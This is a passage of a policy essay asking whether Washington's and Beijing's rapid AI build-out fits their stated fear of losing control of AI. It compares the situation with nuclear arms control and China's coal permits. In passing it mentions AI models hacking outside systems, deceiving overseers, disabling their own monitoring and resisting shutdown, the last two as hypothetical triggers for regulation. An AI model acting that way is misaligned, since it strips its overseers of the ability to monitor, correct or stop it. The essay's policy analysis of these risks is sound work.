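Nuclear weapons are an earlier case of governments building something they feared. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations on behalf of President Harry Truman. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect every country and punish violators, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should ban and destroy the weapons first, and neither side accepted the other's order.

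The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union kept working on its own bomb. Some historians doubt that Baruch's offer was sincere. It would have let the Americans keep their monopoly until they were satisfied with the inspections, and they had reason to expect Stalin to refuse. Still, it was a specific proposal under which the United States would eventually have given up its most powerful weapon.

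The decision on the hydrogen bomb is closer to the two-country example. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing such weapons. They argued that any test that broke the pledge would probably be detectable.

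On 31 January 1950, Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb. According to participants, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and decided he had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1953.

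Few people would say Truman was indifferent to nuclear war, so his decision shows that a leader can fear a technology and still speed up its development because a rival might develop it first. Faster data-centre building therefore does not by itself disprove a stated fear of losing control. But the comparison also reflects badly on Washington and Beijing in 2026, which have published no comparable proposals for mutual limits on AI. Within a year of Hiroshima, Washington had proposed a detailed, if self-serving, plan for mutual limits on nuclear weapons, and Moscow had made a counter-offer.

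They may yet do so. The dialogue began only in 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in 1963, 17 years after Baruch's speech and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) asks whether the current talks resemble the early phases of nuclear arms control, which eventually produced verifiable treaties, or the long, inconclusive record on cyber issues.

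Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries had a good chance of detecting from a distance. Heat and heavy electricity use don't distinguish a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is running a search engine.

### Divided government

The people in Washington who fear one thing may not be the people who license another, though it is convenient to call both "Washington". The political scientist Graham Allison made this argument about the Cuban missile crisis in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He showed that much of what governments do comes from large organisations following their own routines, and that decisions often result from bargaining among officials who see a problem differently because they have different jobs. The outcome may be one that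 none of them would have chosen.

#### Washington's quarrel over chips

American chip policy in November 2026 fits the account in Allison's book. On 13 November Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had all favoured blacklisting it for months, he said, "but Commerce has the pen", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Megaspeed had said there was no evidence of such exports.

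Two days later BIS, part of Commerce, released its rule on renting chips and attributed the text to other parts of the government. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this unprecedented. The 132-page rule still appeared under the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

Even the president's wishes were unclear. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive Nvidia chips "above H100s". Yet the previous December, Trump had announced the sale to China of the H200, a more capable version of the H100. Bessent may have misspoken, but the confusion fits the rest of the episode.

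Congress was a further source of division. Members of both parties attacked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published his department's licence records. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the committee stressed that four of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Only one of the four, Tencent, with about 17% of the approved chips, was already on the list when Commerce approved the sales, so the overlap is weaker evidence of conflict between the two departments than it first appears.

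These divisions and the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed help to explain why Washington opened a route for chip sales in January and restricted rentals in November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rental rule as the first policy response to the scandal. BIS released the rule three days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

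Divided government explains much less of the gap between words and actions, because nobody in this quarrel argued about loss of control. Bessent complained of chips leaking to China, and the senators talked about national security and corruption. If Commerce had lost every argument, the United States would have sold China fewer chips, but it still would not have required anyone to check whether a model could be shut down.

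Divided government helps explain why chip licences lack safety conditions. The government's AI testers and AI control researchers do not write export rules. The testing centre and BIS are in the same department and could easily have worked together, but they had separate jobs.

The explanation fails for the data centres. Trump called for research into AI control and removed Biden's testing requirement on the same day.

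#### Beijing's separate jobs

China's policies also come from different bodies. MOFCOM wrote the draft export controls with the science ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres. The Cyberspace Administration regulates what AI products do inside the country. Lee and Hedlin say the industry ministry and others also share responsibility for AI.

This division of work explains the most puzzling feature of the October draft, which is that it does not cover models used at home. The catalogue is meant to control exports. The division also explains why the planning agency could design a national computing network without requiring the network's customers to test their models, since testing is mostly the responsibility of other agencies.

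Agencies with separate jobs can still share the same aims, though. MOFCOM reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus before the planning agency had it reversed, according to ChinaTalk. The same analysis quotes Xi telling officials in 2020 that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". Officials who heard this from Xi have reason to treat commercial and security controls as a single task. Chinese agencies may well disagree about AI, but they rarely do so in public, and their separate responsibilities are weak evidence that they disagree.

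Divided government cannot explain China's support for open weights. Xi encouraged open source and warned about losing control in the same speech, so no faction was working against him when officials let Moonshot publish Kimi K3.

Leaders can also end many of these disagreements when they want to. Trump reportedly said that Lutnick may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a dispute with China. Asked whether Congress needed to step in, Bessent answered, "We have all the authorities that we need." The president could have used that authority months earlier but didn't, which suggests that he had other priorities and that the division among his officials is partly a result of them.

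## Whether development-first priorities make the words and the actions consistent

Both governments have an official account of how safety fits with fast development. Beijing says that development and security support each other, while Washington says that leading the world in AI is itself a form of security. Under either account, a government could fear losing control of AI and still build quickly without contradicting itself. But a government might also use such an account to justify almost anything it wanted to do.

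### The doctrines in their own terms

Xi set out the Chinese doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission. In the official English text, *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. He gave the old argument that a wealthy country can build a strong army, and a strong army can protect the country. He named eleven fields of security, including nuclear and ecological security. He called political security the "fundamental task", which in practice means keeping the Communist Party in power.

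The doctrine entered AI law in 2023, when seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect that August. Article 3 commits the state to give equal weight to development and security and, in the same sentence, to encourage innovation. Sheehan points out that Xi used the formula again in Shanghai in July 2026; the official English version mentions only "great emphasis on safety and security". Webster writes that the Chinese government knows the two goals can conflict but insists on having both.

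Outsiders call China's priorities "development-first" because Chinese officials have rarely slowed AI in order to keep control of it. Beijing would reject the label. In the 2014 speech, Xi told the party to make national security its top priority. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues, describes Chinese policy since 2023 as both "pro-governance and pro-development".

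Chinese officials have been more cautious about jobs. On 24 October 2026 the State Council asked provincial authorities to take a "steady and cautious" approach to AI in industries that employ many people, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. It also asked them to assess the risk to jobs before approving AI projects likely to cause major employment shocks. So China does not always put development first when officials fear a harm that is close and politically dangerous.

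Washington has no single formula for its AI priorities. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (Akin, 2025) describes Trump's 2025 plan as a roadmap for keeping American leadership in AI. One of the accompanying orders set up a programme to promote American AI technology around the world. In the June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but raises new security considerations, and he promised to enhance both national security and "our global AI dominance".

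Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees that order and a national security memorandum four days later as a turn towards caution, though both still aimed to speed up AI adoption. The change did not extend to regulation. When the White House Accord was signed in September, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

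China's formula names two goals that officials have to balance, so a Chinese official can argue within it that development has gone too far. An American official who believes that leadership is security has less room to make that argument, because slowing down looks like losing both leadership and security.

### The argument that the actions fit

A defender of either government could argue as follows:

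1. The government thinks that losing control of AI is possible.
2. It thinks that falling behind a rival is more likely, or will happen sooner.
3. It thinks it can manage the risk of losing control while development continues.
4. Its present actions leave it free to impose restraint later.

If all four statements are true, building quickly is consistent with the government's stated concern. But it isn't evidence of that concern, because a government that wasn't concerned might also build quickly. Precautions against losing control of AI would be better evidence.

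A less likely danger can be much worse, which also weakens the comparison with falling behind. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance of falling behind, which would do 20 units of harm, and a 2% chance of losing control, which would do 1,000. The expected harms are 10 and 20 units, so losing control is the greater danger.

The government could still have good reason to build, because under the marginal-risk rule the decision depends on how much building changes each risk. If faster development cut the chance of falling behind from 50% to 20%, the government would gain 0.3 × 20 = 6. If it also raised the chance of losing control from 2% to 2.3%, the government would lose 0.003 × 1,000 = 3, so building would be worth it. If it raised that chance to 3%, the loss would be 10, and the government should hold back. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument depends mostly on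 safeguards keeping the added risk small.

Dealing with the closer danger first makes sense only if the government can still deal with the more distant one later.

### Whether they fear falling behind more

Chinese officials have said fairly clearly that people could lose control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September. There is less evidence that Washington shares this concern, because Trump has not said that people might lose control of AI, and his June order uses hacking ability to define which models need special attention.

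China's leaders have historical reasons to fear falling behind. In Shanghai, Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan connects the phrase to the official account of China's past, in which the country missed the industrial revolution, became weak and suffered at the hands of foreign powers.

According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule, and new US limits on renting chips could delay the release until early 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

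Loke's account of Chinese thinking supports the opposite conclusion. She argues that Beijing, by committing to openness, rejects the idea of a race in which a lead of a few months decides everything. If she is right, Chinese leaders could accept a few months' delay for safety testing without fearing disaster, and they would have less excuse for not requiring the tests.

The United States, by contrast, is ahead. Trump's June order opens by saying that the country continues to lead the world in AI. American officials can reasonably worry that the lead is short, especially after Kimi K3, but falling behind is a more distant danger for them than for China. Rivalry may still explain why they hurry, but it gives them less reason to skip inexpensive precautions.

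### Whether safeguards grow with capability

A government that plans to manage the risk as AI develops needs safeguards that improve at least as fast as the models. Safeguards, unlike private beliefs, leave a record in budgets and rules.

#### Spending

The US government spends little on testing what AI companies build, compared with what the companies spend on building it. The Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, or roughly $48,000 for every dollar of the centre's budget. This comparison understates the country's total effort because it leaves out the companies' own safety work and research on AI control funded by other agencies.

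China has no comparable published figure, because several institutes share the work and some also develop models. But money is unlikely to be the obstacle. If Beijing redirected 0.1% of its planned state spending on data centres to testing, testing would receive about $59 million a year, four times the American centre's budget.

#### American requirements

Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers of those models can then join the voluntary testing programme. The order states that its section on this programme does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

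This safeguard does grow with capability, because a model that is better at hacking is more likely to qualify. But hacking is the only ability it measures, so a model that deceived its overseers but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Companies could also decline to take part.

The White House Accord covers more, and it now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the six signatories on 3 December. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

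The Accord could also have more force than its voluntary status suggests. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that a company that breaks its public commitments could face claims of unfair or deceptive practices. A listed company could also face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission if it materially misled investors. But those penalties would punish a company for misleading people about its controls, not for having weak ones, and the companies will apparently write the standards themselves.

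Self-policing has a mixed record. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An external auditor might have noticed the warnings, but that would have helped only if someone had the authority to act on them.

#### Chinese requirements

China's 2023 rules are legally binding, but Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without being subject to these rules, even though it could also lose control of the model at that stage.

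In July, Chinese officials were building a government-led safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Neither concern has much to do with whether people can stop a model.

More relevant rules may be coming. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced safety standards that would apply from a model's development to its use. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report on his remarks, developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would review the rules periodically and give companies a transition period. The standards could cover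 the internal work that the 2023 rules leave out, but nobody outside government can yet tell whether they would require developers to show that they can shut a model down.

The models are improving. Colville reports that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from a recent model's training data, but the model still came within a few points of Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. The result suggests that this safeguard, which looked sensible in the summer, was no longer enough by November, when the new standards were still being prepared, though one benchmark does not prove that the two models are equally dangerous.

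Chinese developers blame part of the problem on Washington. Several told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because a laboratory short of chips is more likely to cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, since extra chips would also let them train larger models, and nothing would oblige them to use any for safety. Still, reduced testing is a real drawback of the export controls, and a licence that reserved some of a buyer's chips for testing would be one way to reduce it.

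Both governments are adding safeguards, which gives the defender's argument some support. But the American measures that expand as AI becomes more capable address hacking, and those that address alignment are voluntary. China's planned measures could prove stronger, but they are not yet in place. For now, it is more accurate to say that both governments hope to manage the risk than that they are managing it.

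### Which actions leave restraint open

The claim that restraint remains possible fails for published weights, which nobody can recall, but it holds better for chip licences and data centres. Washington, for example, allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips overseas for years and then restricted the practice within days. If the forecasts for Zhipu and Moonshot prove right, even a late restriction can have a large effect.

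The option may not last. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers. If they can, American limits on chips will matter much less. Graylin reports a similar argument from critics of export controls, who say that successful workarounds become permanent while the controls remain easy to revise.

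A government that keeps the option of restraining AI later also has to be able to use it. Trump could sign an order requiring safety tests before large training runs, but the government would need people to design the tests, run them and judge the results. If it built that capacity only after an alarming incident, it would probably spend the first months of restraint hiring. Both governments could prepare now without slowing AI developers down.

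### A doctrine that could excuse anything

Critics can object that these doctrines are compatible with whatever a government does. Beijing can describe allowing an open release as promoting development, and blocking one as protecting security. Washington can describe selling chips to China as extending American leadership, and stopping the sales as defending it. No policy would show that either government had abandoned its doctrine, so the doctrine gives outsiders no reason to believe that the government is concerned about losing control of AI.

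The defender's best reply is that a government could make its doctrine testable by announcing in advance what would change its policy. To be useful, the announcement would have to specify an event that others can observe and the action that would follow. For example, a government might declare that if an independent laboratory found a model disabling its own monitoring, the developer could not release the model until the laboratory had tested a repaired version. If the laboratory reported this and officials did nothing, observers could see that the government had broken its promise.

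Neither government has published a trigger of that kind. These are the closest candidates:

| Candidate | What would set it off | What would follow | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "covered frontier model" status | Hacking ability above a classified level | Early government access, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House Accord | Nothing specific | Possible laws or regulations "over time" | No |
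| China's draft export controls | Size, computing power or a top-ten rank | An export licence, automatic for open release | Partly |
| China's planned safety standards | Periodic review | Changes to rules that no longer fit | Not yet |
| Xi's Shanghai speech | Faster progress in AI | Better measures against loss of control | No |

The American threshold comes nearest, because it links a measured ability to a response. But the government has kept the level secret, and as of September it had not released the surrounding framework either. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Keeping a hacking test confidential may be justified, since developers could otherwise train their models to score just below the limit. But officials could publish the response without revealing the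 test.

Xi spoke in Shanghai of a security "line", which Sheehan translates more literally as a "safety bottom-line". The phrase implies that there is a level of danger China will not accept in exchange for growth, but Xi did not say what that level is. The October draft sets precise thresholds for when a technology needs permission to leave the country, but not for when its developer has to stop.

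Governments have understandable reasons to avoid firm triggers. Officials may not know which test results will turn out to matter, and a badly chosen trigger could make them halt a harmless model or ignore a dangerous one. A rival might also exploit a promise to pause. These are good arguments for provisional triggers that officials can revise in public, but weaker arguments for having no triggers.

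### China's carbon pledges and coal permits

China has been accused before, over climate change, of building things that contradict what it says. In September 2020 Xi told the United Nations that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would be carbon neutral before 2060. The following April he promised to "strictly control" new coal-fired power projects and to limit the growth of coal use until 2025.

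China then had severe power shortages in the autumn of 2021 and a drought in 2022 that reduced hydropower. Officials put energy security first. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, two research organisations that track coal plants, counted about 23 gigawatts of new coal power permitted in 2021, 106 in 2022 and 114 in 2023. Permits fell to about 67 gigawatts in 2024. The total for 2022 to 2024, 287 gigawatts, is more than three times the record peak demand of Texas.

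In 2023 China was building wind and solar power faster than any country ever had, though an observer at the time might well have concluded that its climate pledges meant nothing. In December 2020 Xi had set a target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and China passed it in 2024. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimates that China's carbon dioxide emissions were flat or fell slightly from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Many coal plants run only about half the time.

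Emissions may not have peaked for good, because a hot summer or an industrial boom could push them up again. So far, though, Xi's general pledge looks achievable, while his more specific promise to control new coal projects looks broken. Observers who looked only at the permits would have been too pessimistic about emissions, while the speeches alone would not have led them to expect so many coal plants.

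This history gives some support to the view that China can pursue development and still deal with a danger later, but less than it first appears to, for three reasons.

Xi's climate pledges had numbers and dates. Outsiders can estimate China's emissions from fuel and industrial data, so they can tell whether it is meeting them. Nobody could make a similar estimate of whether AI is "always under human control".

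Clean energy was also good business. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars became some of China's most successful exports, and they reduced its dependence on imported oil. A government with no interest in the climate could have supported all three for those reasons. Some AI safety work is also profitable, because companies want agents that follow instructions. But a developer that delays a model to find out whether it deceives its overseers mostly loses money.

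The damage from waiting also differs. Carbon dioxide from a coal plant stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so its harm is no easier to reverse than the release of a model's weights. But that harm builds up gradually, and each year of delay adds a roughly predictable amount. With AI, a government might see little harm for years and then face a model it could not contain. Developing first and correcting later is much riskier when nobody knows at what point correction will no longer be possible.

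### Consistent with concern, or evidence of it

Most of the defender's argument holds for actions governments can reverse, such as building data centres or licensing a limited number of chips, provided officials believe their safeguards will keep up. It is weaker for open weights.

Building AI is not evidence that a government is concerned about losing control of it, since an unconcerned government would have built it too. Evidence of concern would have to come from a step that an unconcerned government would be less likely to take.

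The planned Chinese standards could be such a step if they are binding and require developers to report when a model resists shutdown. A duty to report data leaks would show much less, since officials have other reasons to want that information. The Accord's new dates are weak evidence for now, because an administration under pressure after a summer of break-ins might have set them whatever it believed. They would become stronger evidence if an auditor reported that a company could not control one of its models and the White House then insisted that the company keep that model offline.
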